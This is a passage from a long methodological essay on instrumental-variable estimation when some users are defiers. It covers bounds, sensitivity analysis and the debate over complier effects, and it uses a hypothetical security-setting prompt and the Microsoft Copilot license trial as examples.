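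For a binary offer, the average weights on always-takers and never-takers must add up to the same total as those on compliers and defiers, so no weights can isolate compliers when there are defiers. Navjeevan and colleagues prove that if no suitable weights exist, no other method can recover the quantity either, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. The next table shows the average weight each type would need for four quantities. A quantity is identified if the first two weights add up to the same total as the last two.

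| Quantity | Always-takers | Never-takers | Compliers | Defiers | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake with the offer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Compliers minus defiers (the first stage) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Share of compliers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Share whose uptake depends on the offer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

Ruling out defiers removes their column, and Abadie's kappa then gives the other three types the weights needed for the share of compliers.

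*When does IV identification not restrict outcomes?* (Goff, 2024) gives a similar test for treatment effects. To identify the average effect on a group defined by D1 and D0, an analyst must find two numbers, a1 and a0, such that a1 × D1 + a0 × D0 equals 1 for everyone in the group and 0 for everyone else. If there are always-takers or never-takers, a1 and a0 must also sum to zero. Compliers then get a1 and defiers get −a1, so neither type can get 1 while the other gets 0. When all four types are present, the average effect is not identified for compliers, defiers or any other group defined by how users respond to the offer.

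These results are consistent with de Chaisemartin's. Goff explains that the compliers-defiers condition falls outside his theorem because it restricts how effects relate to types, and because the remaining compliers are only part of a type. But a company that relies on this condition has to defend it separately for each outcome, since compliers who match the defiers in security incidents may not match them in hours of use. Monotonicity is an assumption about uptake alone, so a company that has defended it once can use it for every outcome.

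The remaining compliers may also be different people for different outcomes. Suppose the company estimates that the mode prevents one incident per hundred users and takes twenty minutes a week from each user. Even if the condition holds for both outcomes, the two estimates may apply to different groups, so the company can't simply weigh the prevented incidents against the lost time.

### Offers that work in one direction within each group

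If recorded traits distinguish the users whom the offer encourages from those whom it discourages, computing a Wald ratio for each group avoids the problem, as the earlier two-group example showed. In a group where the offer lowers uptake, the ITT and the first stage both change sign, so the ratio is the effect on that group's defiers. Monotonicity has to hold only within each group, and its direction can differ between groups.

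Suppose that in the safer-mode example all the defiers, and none of the compliers, had opened the security settings in the month before the experiment. Estimating the effect separately would give −10 points for users who had opened the settings and −2 for the rest. Weighting these estimates by the number of users in each group who respond to the offer gives −3.6 points, while the pooled data give a misleading +0.67.

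The same approach repairs the estimate from the detailed prompt, provided that the company knows who is worried. The separate ratios are −6 points for worried users and −1 for the others. Weighted by how much uptake moves in either direction, they average −4 points. Two-stage least squares still gives −16 if the company only adds worry as a control, but it gives −5.5 with a separate first stage for each group, which lets the offer's effect on uptake differ between them. The regression gives extra weight to the group with the larger first stage, so its estimate differs from −4, but both figures are averages of the two groups' real effects.

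Recorded traits will seldom separate users so neatly, and an imperfect split can make matters worse. In the version of the example where half of the defiers are high-risk, each half of the experiment has 11,750 high-risk users, including 2,500 defiers and 2,000 compliers. If the mode's effects are still −10 points for defiers and −2 for compliers, the prompt causes 250 incidents among these defiers, prevents 40 among these compliers, and lowers the group's uptake by 500 users. Dividing 210 additional incidents by 500 fewer users gives a Wald ratio of −42 points, more than four times the effect on defiers. For users who are not high-risk, the ratio is −0.7 points, about a third of the true complier effect.

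Smaller groups may be more likely to contain users who all respond in the same direction, but their estimates are noisier. With 1,000 users in each half and uptake near 15%, the standard error of a group's first stage is about 1.6 points. If the prompt truly raises uptake by 1 point, the company will see a fall about a quarter of the time and mistake the group's compliers for defiers. Choosing the groups before looking at the results, and having a reason to expect the prompt to discourage some of them, makes this mistake less likely but doesn't show that everyone within a group responds in the same direction.

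## View three: without monotonicity only a range is justified

The compliers-defiers condition gives a company a single number, but the company can't check the condition or identify the users the number describes. Some economists and statisticians instead report the whole range of effects that fit the data and the assumptions they are sure of. They then add assumptions one at a time to show how much each one narrows the range. Charles Manski and James Robins derived the first such ranges around 1990, and Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl refined them in 1997 for experiments with partial uptake. Manski argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, so an analyst should start with the weakest.

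This approach starts by choosing the effect to estimate. Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2024) call this "forward engineering" in their survey, *Instrumental Variables with Unobserved Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects*. They contrast it with "reverse engineering", which starts with an estimator such as the Wald ratio and then looks for an interpretation. Manski, Robins, Balke and Pearl studied the average treatment effect (ATE), which here is the average effect of the setting if every user had it on rather than off.

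### A range for all users

In the safer-mode example with defiers, the company observes four groups of users.

| Offer and uptake | Users | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Offered, on | 30,000 | 2,400 |
| Offered, off | 70,000 | 3,600 |
| Not offered, on | 15,000 | 1,700 |
| Not offered, off | 85,000 | 4,200 |

To find the ATE, the company needs the incident rate if everyone had the mode on, E(Y1), and the rate if everyone had it off, E(Y0). In the offered half, the 30,000 users with the mode on had 2,400 incidents. The other 70,000 had it off, and anywhere from none to all of them might have had an incident with it on. E(Y1) therefore lies between 2.4% and 72.4%. The same calculation for the unoffered half puts E(Y1) between 1.7% and 86.7%. Since both halves are random samples of the same population, E(Y1) must lie in both ranges, which leaves 2.4% to 72.4%.

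For E(Y0), the unoffered half gives 4.2% to 19.2% and the offered half gives 3.6% to 33.6%, which leaves 4.2% to 19.2%. The ATE is smallest when E(Y1) is at its lowest and E(Y0) at its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

2.4 − 19.2 = −16.8 points and 72.4 − 4.2 = +68.2 points

The range is 85 points wide. Sampling error adds about 0.3 points at each end, and enrolling more users would remove only that. In general,

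Width ≤ P(D = 0 | Z = 1) + P(D = 1 | Z = 0) = 1 − First stage

Here the two terms are the 70% of offered users who leave the mode off and the 15% of unoffered users who turn it on. An analyst who ignored the offer would get a range 100 points wide, from −24.35 to +75.65. The random offer narrows the range by 15 points, and a more persuasive offer would narrow it further.

### How the Balke-Pearl bounds can be tighter

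The simple calculation puts limits on E(Y1) and E(Y0) separately, although the same users produce both. Balke and Pearl sort users by uptake type and by whether they would have an incident with the mode on and with it off. There are four uptake types and four incident patterns, which make 16 types of user. A linear program finds the smallest and largest ATE among all mixtures of these types that reproduce the observed counts. *Sensitivity of Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters to Violations of Monotonicity* (Yap, 2025) explains that modeling uptake types and both potential outcomes jointly gives sharp bounds when the outcome has a limited number of values, meaning that no narrower range is justified without further assumptions.

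An extreme case shows what this can add. Suppose that half of the offered users and half of the unoffered users have the mode on. None of the offered users with the mode on has an incident, but all of the unoffered users with it on do. Always-takers would have the same incident rate in both groups, so there can't be any. The offered users with the mode on must therefore be compliers, and the unoffered users with it on must be defiers. Each type makes up 50% of the population, so there are no never-takers either. With the mode on, all defiers and no compliers would have an incident, so E(Y1) is 50%.

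Suppose also that, in each half, 10% of users have the mode off and have an incident. In the offered half these users are defiers, and in the unoffered half they are compliers, so E(Y0) is 20%. The ATE is exactly +30 points. The simple calculation would give only a range of −10 to +40 points, and the Wald ratio would be undefined because the first stage is zero.

The Balke-Pearl bounds can be narrower than the simple bounds only if the observed counts rule out a population with no defiers. In the safer-mode example, the counts fit a population with no defiers, so both methods give a range of −16.8 to +68.2.

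Assuming there are no defiers doesn't narrow this range either, as Noack points out. The uncertainty comes mainly from always-takers, whom nobody observes with the mode off, and never-takers, whom nobody observes with it on. The fewer defiers there are, the more users belong to these two groups. If the company knew that 15% of users were defiers, the range would narrow to between −3.7 and +54.9. When the data are consistent with monotonicity, an analyst who wants the ATE can therefore drop the assumption without widening the range.

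### A range for the complier effect

For the complier effect, monotonicity makes the difference between a range and a single number. The formula derived earlier shows what happens without it:

Complier effect = (First stage × Wald ratio + P(defier) × defier effect) / (First stage + P(defier))

The first stage and the Wald ratio come from the data. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst tries different values for the share of defiers and the effect on them. Suppose the company is willing to assume that the mode changes the defiers' incident rate by at most 10 points in either direction. With 5% defiers, the complier effect then lies between

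(0.15 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.20 = −2 and (0.15 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.20 = +3

The next table repeats this for other shares, up to the cap of 15%. It also gives the range with no limit on the defiers' effect, calculated from Noack's formulas for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Defiers | Compliers | Complier effect, no limit on defier effect | Complier effect, defier effect within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
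| 0% | 15% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 16% | −5.6 to 6.9 | 0 to 1.25 |
| 5% | 20% | −17.5 to 9.0 | −2 to 3 |
| 10% | 25% | −14.0 to 7.2 | −3.6 to 4.4 |
| 15% | 30% | −6.0 to 6.0 | −4.7 to 5.3 |

The ranges in the third column are widest in the middle rows. At the cap there are no always-takers, so all the offered users with the mode on are compliers, and their incident rate is exactly 8%. But a company that believes *at most* 15% of users are defiers must also allow for every smaller share, which gives a range of about −19 to +11. Duarte proves that a range based on a maximum share never shrinks as the maximum rises.

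In this example, the true complier effect is −2 points and 5% of users are defiers. The true effect is at the lower end of the range in the last column because the defiers' effect of −10 points is as large as the limit allows. A company that had set the limit at 5 points would have reported a range of −0.75 to +1.75, which excludes the true effect.

### When the sign is lost

Often the most useful result is how far monotonicity can fail before the sign of the effect becomes uncertain. In the safer-mode example with the 10-point limit, the effect is no longer certain to be positive once the share of defiers reaches 1%. Without a limit, this happens when the share reaches the size of the ITT, here 0.1%, so when the ITT is small, even a small share of defiers can make the sign uncertain. In the voting trial described earlier, the estimated threshold was 1.06%, but Duarte's 95% lower confidence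 limit for it is 0.75%.

Noack plots this threshold as a curve. For each share of defiers, it shows the largest difference between compliers' and defiers' outcomes at which the conclusion still holds. Readers can use the curve to check whether the conclusion holds under their own assumptions about both quantities. *Doubly robust machine learning for an instrumental variable study of surgical care* (2023) similarly reports the smallest combinations of the share of defiers and the difference in effects that would reverse the estimate's sign. Martin Huber's *Sensitivity checks for the local average treatment effect* (2014) offers separate checks for failures of monotonicity and of the exclusion restriction.

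Noack's application uses the family-size data that de Chaisemartin also studied. Among 211,983 mothers, the Wald estimate is that a third child lowers employment by 13 percentage points, and the first stage is 6 points. With no limit on the share of defiers, the data can't establish that the effect is negative. Noack then adopts de Chaisemartin's upper limit of 5% on that share, but the negative sign still holds only if the employment rates of compliers and defiers differ by less than 5 points, both with and without a third child. Noack considers this "quite a strong assumption" and concludes that the result is not robust.

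De Chaisemartin is more optimistic about the same data because he expects a third child to affect compliers and defiers similarly. The two economists disagree mainly about how similar compliers and defiers are, which the data can't determine. The conclusion also depends on the outcome being measured. For the logarithm of annual wages, Noack finds that the effect remains negative with 5% defiers.

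Picchetti (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence*, also finds the employment result highly sensitive. That analysis allows the instrument to depart from randomness and some people to be defiers. Of these two problems, a company that assigns offers by computer needs to worry only about defiers.

### Ranges for the effect of a new policy

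A company may also want to predict what a different offer would do. Suppose there are no defiers, and a stronger prompt would persuade another 5% of users, all currently never-takers. If the mode changes their incident rate by at most 10 points, the average effect on everyone who responds to the stronger prompt is between −2 and +3 points. The range and the arithmetic are the same as for 5% defiers, since in both cases the average includes a group whose effect is unknown.

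Yap combines the two problems in a study of mothers' employment, using 1990 data on 380,007 women. Yap asks what the complier effect of a third child would be if a small childcare subsidy turned 1% of never-takers into compliers and 1% of compliers into always-takers, assuming that a third child lowers each group's employment by 0 to 30 points. If there are no defiers, the predicted effect is between −10.3 and −7.4 points, close to the complier effect of −8.3 points without the subsidy.

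Once there is one defier for every five compliers, the range extends below −13.4 points, the ordinary regression estimate. Yap then calls the range uninformative, because economists use the instrument here to correct a regression estimate they think is too negative. De Chaisemartin's limit of 5% corresponds to more than two defiers for every five compliers, so it is too loose for Yap's prediction.

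Newer formulas can give tighter ranges for policy effects, but some of them assume monotonicity. *Partial Identification of Policy-Relevant Treatment Effects with Instrumental Variables via Optimal Transport* (Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses the whole distribution of outcomes instead of only averages. In an application to subsidies for mosquito nets, its ranges are substantially narrower than those from an earlier method. However, it assumes that people take the treatment when their resistance to it falls below a threshold, and that the instrument moves this threshold. This is equivalent to assuming there are no defiers, so a company that doubts monotonicity can't use these formulas.

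### Are the ranges too wide to use?

One objection is that nobody can act on a range of −17 to +68 points. A product team has to decide whether to promote the mode, and it can't tell from this range whether the mode helps.

Manski would reply that the width of the range reflects how little the analyst has assumed. In the safer-mode example, 70 of the 85 points come from offered users who left the mode off. The analyst never observes these users with the mode on, so any single number for all users rests on an assumption about them. To get a narrower range, the analyst can state an assumption that people familiar with the product find believable and see how much the range shrinks.

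Two assumptions narrow the range for the ATE considerably. The first is that users whom the company didn't observe with the mode on would have an incident rate of at most 20% with it on, and likewise for users it didn't observe with the mode off. This leaves some margin, since the highest rate in the four observed groups is 11.3%. The second is that the mode never causes an incident.

| Assumptions | Range for the ATE (points) | Width |
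|---|---|---|
| None, ignoring the offer | −24.35 to 75.65 | 100 |
| Offer is random and acts only through uptake | −16.8 to 68.2 | 85 |
| As in row 2, with no defiers | −16.8 to 68.2 | 85 |
| As in row 2, with unobserved rates at most 20% | −4.8 to 12.2 | 17 |
| As in row 2, and the mode never causes an incident | −16.8 to −0.1 | 16.7 |
| As in row 2, with both of these assumptions | −4.8 to −0.1 | 4.7 |

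The limit on incident rates narrows the range by four-fifths, because it shrinks every unknown part of the calculation by that proportion. Under the other assumption, that the mode never causes an incident, the rate with everyone's mode on can't exceed the rate observed in either half, so it is at most 5.9%. The rate with everyone's mode off can't be lower than either observed rate, so it is at least 6.0%.

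Under both assumptions, the company can conclude that the mode would prevent between 0.1 and 4.8 incidents per hundred users each month. The lower figure is within sampling error of zero, but the company can still use the upper one to limit how much it spends on getting everyone to use the mode.

Assuming that the mode never causes an incident also narrows the range for the complier effect. With 5% defiers and the 10-point limit, the range shrinks from between −2 and +3 to between −2 and 0. A harmless mode can't raise the incident rate among compliers, so a positive ITT can come only from defiers. The example's ITT of 0.1 points would require at least 0.1% of users to be defiers, or at least 1% if the 10-point limit holds. Chance could explain an ITT of that size with 100,000 users in each half, but probably not with a million. The company would then have to give up either monotonicity or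 the belief that the mode is harmless.

Critics can still object that these assumptions are judgments. For example, the 20% limit would be too low if some never-takers responded to the mode by moving risky work to an unprotected device. Critics can also object that a company could choose whichever assumptions produce the answer it wants. Choosing the limits before looking at the results and publishing every row of the table would both reduce this danger.

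Past records can narrow the range. If 7.2% of users had an incident each month before the mode existed, and the threats have not changed, then E(Y0) is 7.2%. Together with the 20% limit, this lowers the top of the range from 12.2 points to 9.2 and leaves the bottom at −4.8. All the remaining uncertainty is about how the mode would affect users who declined it.

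## View four: the complier effect is the wrong quantity for the decision

Some critics argue that the complier effect would seldom settle a company's decision, even if the company knew the effect exactly and none of its users were defiers. The company has to decide whether to keep sending a prompt, switch a setting on for everyone or withdraw it, but the complier effect is an average over only the users whom one prompt happened to persuade.

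### A group chosen by the offer

In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, Deaton (2010) imagines a study of whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. The government designates some cities as infrastructure zones, and economists use the designation as the instrument. The Wald ratio then estimates the average effect in the cities that built a station because of the designation. This is generally neither the average effect in all cities nor the average in the designated ones, and the government may have no interest in it. Statisticians normally define the quantity they want and then look for an estimator. Deaton criticizes researchers for letting their choice of instrument determine the quantity and then declaring that it was the one they were looking for.

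Deaton does not mind that the estimate is local. He objects that nobody describes in advance the group over which it averages.

In *Comparing IV with structural models*, Heckman and Urzua (2010) start from a rule they call Marschak's Maxim, which is to choose the estimator that answers a well-posed economic question with the fewest assumptions. In a passage that Imbens quotes, they complain that it is often hard to say which interesting economic question an instrumental variables estimate answers. They favor explicit models of how people choose a treatment, and point out that researchers can use data to test a key assumption of such models.

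The epidemiologists Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, reject a common defense of the complier effect, that compliers are the only people whose behavior anyone can change. They argue that a different instrument would have changed the behavior of different people. A health authority also can't write a policy for compliers, because it doesn't know who they are.

A company that tests two prompts for the same safer mode could run into this problem. Suppose there are no defiers, and the prompts have these results:

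| | Banner | Email about recent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 20% | 8% |
| Complier effect (points) | −3 | −6 |
| ITT (points) | −0.6 | −0.48 |
| Incidents prevented per 100,000 users | 600 | 480 |

The email has the larger complier effect, but the banner prevents more incidents. The email could still be the better choice if the mode is a nuisance, since the banner leads 12,000 more users to turn it on to prevent another 120 incidents. The company can make that comparison without the complier effect, because the ITT and the first stage give the number of incidents prevented and the number of users who turned the mode on.

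The two prompts also need to be randomized separately. In lecture slides, Heckman (2023) warns that when instruments are correlated, using one at a time does not generally show the effect of changing that one alone. If users who get the email are also more likely to see the banner, the email's estimate mixes the effects of both.

Locking the setting for the half without the offer weakens part of the critics' case, because the company can then identify and contact the compliers who got the offer. It still can't identify the compliers in the other half.

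### Imbens's reply

Imbens argues that researchers report the complier effect because estimates for other groups are less credible, not because it is "the sole or primary effect of interest". In the Vietnam draft study, for example, some men were never-takers because poor health kept them out of the military, so researchers can't use the draft to estimate how service would have affected their earnings.

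Sometimes compliers are the right group. If a government wanted to compensate men for being forced to serve, it would need the average loss among those who served only because of the draft. The complier effect would help it set the payment but not choose the recipients, because the government couldn't tell these men apart from draft-eligible men who would have volunteered anyway.

Imbens also argues that the complier effect is informative even alongside a range for the whole population's average effect. In his example, a trial offers a drug to a random group, nobody else can get it, and half of the patients are compliers. The data are compatible with an average effect on survival among all patients anywhere from −25 to +25 percentage points. That range can be the same whether the complier effect is −12.5 or +12.5 points, but Imbens expects a decision maker to be much less willing to give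 everyone the drug if it is −12.5. The probabilities in his footnote don't produce these figures, but the example works if the share of never-takers who survive without the drug is 37.5% when the complier effect is −12.5 points and 62.5% when it is +12.5.

The best rejoinder is that the range for all patients already accounts for the drug's effect on compliers. If two trials give the same range but different complier effects, the difference should change a decision about all patients only if it is evidence about never-takers, so Imbens's decision maker is extrapolating from compliers to never-takers.

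Swanson and Hernán make this argument in general form. Imbens had compared an estimate for compliers to a trial that enrolled only men in his 2014 review, and they ask why anyone would want the results of such a trial. One reason is to make decisions about men, but doctors can't recognize compliers the way they can recognize men. The other is to extrapolate to women, which requires assuming that the treatment affects both sexes similarly. But researchers usually settle for the complier effect because they expect effects to differ too much between people to estimate the average for everyone.

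Their reanalysis of the flu-letter experiment shows how far apart the two averages can be. The complier effect of vaccination on hospitalization was about −12 points, while the average effect for all patients could be anywhere from −24 to +64 without assuming monotonicity. Swanson and Hernán then assumed monotonicity, and that at most 10% of never-takers would be hospitalized if vaccinated and at most 10% of always-takers if not vaccinated. This narrowed the range to between −7 and +2. Lowering the limit for never-takers to 5% gave −7 to −2, which would mean that vaccinating everyone helps, but by much less than 12 points. Compliers were about 12% of patients, so a 12-point reduction among them lowers the overall rate by only 1.5 points.

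Still, extrapolation doesn't require effects to be identical. Imbens imagines California officials who are considering smaller classes and have studies from Tennessee, Israel and Connecticut. None of the studies measures the effect in California, but a benefit in all three places should make the officials more confident of a benefit there. Similarly, if the safer mode protects compliers by blocking a route of attack, it probably protects some other users too. The disagreement is about how closely compliers resemble everyone else, and it can't be settled in general because the answer depends on the setting and the prompt.

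### Which quantity answers which decision

In the safer-mode example with defiers, the mode lowers the incident rate by 2 points for compliers and 10 for defiers, yet the ITT is +0.1 points and the Wald ratio is +0.67. As in the discussion of locks, 20% of always-takers would have an incident each month without the mode, and 12% have one with it. Suppose also that the mode would lower the never-takers' rate from 4% to 3%. The company's decisions depend on different quantities.

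| Question | Quantity | True value (points) | Can the prompt experiment estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we keep sending this prompt? | ITT | +0.1 | Yes |
| Did the mode help the users this prompt persuaded? | Complier effect | −2 | Only with an assumption about defiers |
| Should everyone have the mode, rather than no one? | ATE | −2.35 | Only as a range |
| Should we turn it on for everyone who has it off now? | Rate with everyone on, minus current rate | −1.05 | Only as a range |
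| Should we withdraw it? | Rate with everyone off, minus current rate | +1.3 | Only as a range |

The ITT requires neither monotonicity nor the exclusion restriction. If the prompt frightens some users into choosing better passwords, the ITT correctly includes the incidents this prevents, because sending the prompt to more people would have the same side effect. It requires random assignment and no interference between users, and it measures the effect of this prompt on these users. With 100,000 users in each half, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to +0.3 percentage points. The company couldn't be sure that the prompt does harm, but it could rule out a benefit of more than about one incident per thousand users.

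The ITT doesn't measure whether the mode works. A differently worded prompt for the same mode could have a negative ITT, so the company should consider rewriting the prompt before giving up on promoting the mode.

Deaton recommends a similar focus on the direct relationship between instrument and outcome, which economists call the reduced form. He argues that economists and other social scientists can productively discuss why the relationship exists, which is harder with an instrumental variables estimate. In the safer-mode example, the reduced form is the ITT. A product team that saw incidents rise after a prompt would want to know why, and might discover that the prompt was putting people off.

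The ATE compares everyone having a setting with nobody having it. It is usually used to decide whether a company should turn the setting on for everyone, but it overstates the benefit of doing so if some users already have it on. In the example, 15% of unprompted users already have the mode on and get its protection, so requiring it for everyone would prevent 1.05 incidents per hundred users, not the 2.35 given by the ATE.

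The two figures can even have opposite signs. Suppose the mode raised never-takers' incident rate by 1 point instead of lowering it, because they moved risky work to an unprotected device. The ATE would still be −1.05 points, but switching the mode on for everyone would raise the incident rate by 0.25 points, because it would cause more incidents among never-takers than it prevented among compliers. The company needs to know how the mode affects users who currently have it off. Most of them are never-takers, the group the prompt experiment provides the least information about.

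Withdrawing the mode would affect only the users who have it on now. In the example, their incident rate would rise by an average of 8.7 points, more than four times the size of the complier effect. Incident records from before the mode existed could help the company estimate the rise.

### Why a prompt may miss high-risk users

People often choose based on things they know about themselves that a researcher doesn't. In Mogstad and Torgovitsky's example of college, someone with a talent for abstract reasoning may earn much more with a degree, while a talented welder may earn about the same either way, so the people who enroll tend to be the ones who gain from it. Safety settings probably attract users in a similar way. A journalist who expects to be attacked may turn on the safer mode as soon as it appears, and is then an always-taker. The prompt then mainly persuades people who had little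 reason to look for the mode.

A company can check this with a complier profile if it recorded users' risk beforehand and there are no defiers. Suppose 10% of users are high-risk, and the prompt raises uptake from 60% to 62% among them and from 5% to 27% among everyone else. High-risk users contribute only 10% × 2, or 0.2 points, of the overall 20-point first stage, so only 1% of compliers are high-risk.

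The complier effect is then almost entirely the effect on low-risk users. If the mode halves everyone's incident rate, from 20% to 10% for high-risk users and from 4% to 2% for the rest, the complier effect is −2.1 points and the ATE is −2.8. The effect on high-risk users is −10 points, so a company that judged the mode by its complier effect would badly underestimate how much it helps the people it was built for.

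A separate Wald ratio for high-risk users would solve this in principle. But with 100,000 users in each half of the experiment, only 10,000 in each half are high-risk, and the prompt changes uptake for 200 of them. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of −10 would extend almost 50 points in each direction.

High-risk users could also be rare among compliers because they refuse the mode. The journalist might decline it despite the danger because their work requires live browsing. Uptake among unprompted high-risk users distinguishes the two explanations. In the example, 60% of them use the mode, so most already have it. If only 5% did, most would be never-takers, and the company might do more good by making the mode less restrictive than by changing the prompt. The company can run these checks only for traits it recorded.

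### Extending the estimate to other users

Economists who want to extrapolate often use marginal treatment effects. The method uses the threshold model mentioned earlier, in which each user has some resistance to the setting and turns it on if that resistance is below a threshold. The offer raises the threshold, so there are no defiers. In the original safer-mode example, without defiers, the 10% of users with the least resistance are always-takers, the next 20% are compliers and the other 70% are never-takers. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among users at a given rank of resistance. Averaging it from the 10th to the 30th percentile gives the complier effect, and averaging it over all ranks gives the ATE.

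According to Mogstad and Torgovitsky, this approach has the advantage of making researchers state which effect they want and which extra assumptions they use to estimate it. In the example, the company can estimate four incident rates: 12% for always-takers with the mode on, 5% for compliers with it on, 8% for compliers with it off, and 4% for never-takers with it off. It can't estimate from the data the rates for always-takers with the mode off or never-takers with it on. The next table gives these two rates under four assumptions.

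| Assumption | Always-takers, mode off | Never-takers, mode on | ATE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mode lowers every group's rate by 3 points | 15% | 1% | −3.0 |
| The mode lowers every group's rate by the same proportion | 19.2% | 2.5% | −2.4 |
| The mode affects only compliers | 12% | 4% | −0.6 |
| Rates change with resistance along straight lines | 9.3% | −16% | −14.3 |

All four assumptions fit the observed rates exactly, and only the last can be ruled out. With the mode on, the incident rate falls from 12% among always-takers to 5% among compliers, and extending that line to the never-takers gives them a rate far below zero, which is impossible. A curve that stays between 0 and 1 would avoid this, but the answer would still depend on the curve's shape. Of the remaining assumptions, an equal proportional reduction seems the most natural for a mode that blocks some fraction of attacks,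 but the experiment can't confirm it.

Imbens explains that without such assumptions, the model determines the ATE only if some values of the instrument bring uptake close to zero and others bring it close to 100%. The example's prompt raises uptake only from 10% to 30%. He therefore prefers to report the complier effect and to list any estimates for the whole population separately, with their assumptions.

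### The Microsoft Copilot trial

The choice between the ITT and the complier effect matters most when many people have a tool but use it only occasionally. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a case, a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Copilot is a productivity tool, not a safety setting, but the trial had a similar design. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 7,137 workers at 66 large firms took part, and each firm gave licenses to a random half of its participants. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft. Dillon and colleagues state that the company reviewed the paper for privacy concerns and that they had full discretion over the results.

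Over 90% of the workers with a license used Copilot at least once in six months, but the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% at the start and settled at about 37%. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did, perhaps because some firms offered more training.

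Dillon and colleagues estimated the effect of getting a Copilot license and, using the license as an instrument, the effect of regular use, which they defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Hours per week | Average before the trial | Effect of a license (ITT) | Effect of regular use (complier effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
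| Working time in email-free blocks of 30 minutes or more | 26.2 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.08 | +0.19 |

All the effects except those on meetings are statistically significant. The two email estimates imply that a license turned about 36% of workers into regular users. Defiers are unlikely to be a problem, because few people would use Copilot regularly only if their employer had denied them a license. However, some workers in the control group did get one.

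The complier effect depends heavily on the definition of regular use. Dillon and colleagues note that if any use counted as uptake, the estimate would be very close to the ITT. Since about 90% of licensed workers used Copilot at least once, the email effect would be around −1.4 hours instead of −3.56. The stricter definition also makes the exclusion restriction less plausible. A worker who used Copilot in 40% of weeks counts as untreated, so the estimate attributes any time that worker saved to the regular users.

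A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. If workers save time only in weeks when they use Copilot, and nobody in the control group used it, then an average saving of 1.29 hours a week, with use in 41% of weeks, means about 3.1 hours saved per week of use. Someone who used it in 70% of weeks would save an average of 2.2 hours a week, well below 3.56. Swanson and Hernán note more generally that the complier effect does not extend naturally to treatments that people start and stop. Lockdown Mode would present the same problem, because users can switch it off for a single chat.

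Earlier the same year, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, had reported results from 56 of the firms and over 6,000 workers. A license reduced time spent reading email by 12 minutes a week, and the estimate for actual users was 31 minutes. They expected the long-run effect to fall between the two. More workers would use such tools as the tools became more familiar, which would raise the average effect of a license, but these later users might benefit less than the early adopters.

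They also said that the ITT suits an organization that wants to know the effect of handing out a license that may go unused, while the estimate for users suits one that has a strong training program or plans to take back unused licenses. An employer that takes back unused licenses can see who uses Copilot regularly and let those workers keep theirs. Nearly all of them are compliers, so this policy applies almost exclusively to compliers, which Swanson and Hernán thought impossible in general. The estimate is a less reliable guide to the effect of training, because people who become regular users after a course may differ from those who did so without one.

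The long-run effect could also lie outside the range. The median worker in the trial had one close coworker with Copilot, or about 12% of their team. Dillon and colleagues suggest that this may be why time in meetings didn't change, since people can reorganize their own email but need others' cooperation to shorten a meeting. If whole teams adopted the tool and changed how they worked, the savings could exceed even the estimate for regular users. Both estimates compare workers with and without Copilot in firms where most people don't have it, so neither measures the effect of giving it to everyone.

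## Do safety offers turn users away, and can the data show it?

Defiers were unlikely in the Copilot trial, but a safety prompt could plausibly create some. Economists disagree about how likely defiers are and how much they matter, so a company would want to know how often prompts put people off and whether its own data could show it.

### Reasons a prompt might put users off

In a 2003 experiment, Johnson and Goldstein asked online respondents whether they would become organ donors. When respondents had to opt in, 23 of 54 agreed (43%). When they were donors unless they opted out, 50 of 61 remained donors (82%). In *Counting Defiers*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) suggest that some respondents may see any default as a threat to their autonomy and go against it. These respondents would be defiers, who opt in when the default is not to donate and opt out when the default is to donate. We can't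 confirm from this experiment that any defiers existed, because each respondent saw only one default. Kessler and Roth (2025) studied people who actually registered as donors and found an average effect close to zero. The default either moved almost nobody or drove away about as many people as it attracted.

Rewards can provoke a similar reaction, because a payment may crowd out a person's own reasons for doing something. Christy and Kowalski cite research on blood donation and vaccination that raises this concern. A company that offered a free month's subscription for turning on a safer mode would run the same risk.

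A user might also dismiss a prompt and consider the matter closed. Without the prompt, the same user might have found the mode two weeks later, after reading about an attack. Whether this user counts as a defier depends on when the company measures uptake. After one week the mode is off either way, but after a month it would be on only without the prompt. A company that measures incidents over a month but uptake after a week could overlook such users.

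Finally, a prompt can make users aware of a setting's drawbacks. *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!* (2019) reviews research on two-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity when they log in. The extra step takes mental effort, though a feeling of greater security sometimes makes up for it. In one study, 37% to 44% of users, depending on the method, had adopted it only because they had to. In another, users got used to it, and some began using it on other accounts. A prompt that emphasizes the inconvenience could deter people who would have come to accept it. Lockdown Mode has larger drawbacks because it removes features that people use every day.

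De Paula and Tamer note that a decision aid, by giving clearer information, may draw some people into a treatment and others out of it. This also applies to an honest description of a safety setting, which is a decision aid.

Potential reasons for defiance are easy to find. Christy and Kowalski used language models to analyze 2,080 papers on randomized trials associated with J-PAL, a research center that studies poverty, and more than 60% of the papers described a mechanism that could create defiers. But describing a mechanism doesn't show that defiers exist, and none of the studies above identifies a group whose uptake of a safety setting fell because of a prompt. A company has reason to check for defiers, but these studies don't estimate how many to expect.

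### Lower uptake and worse outcomes

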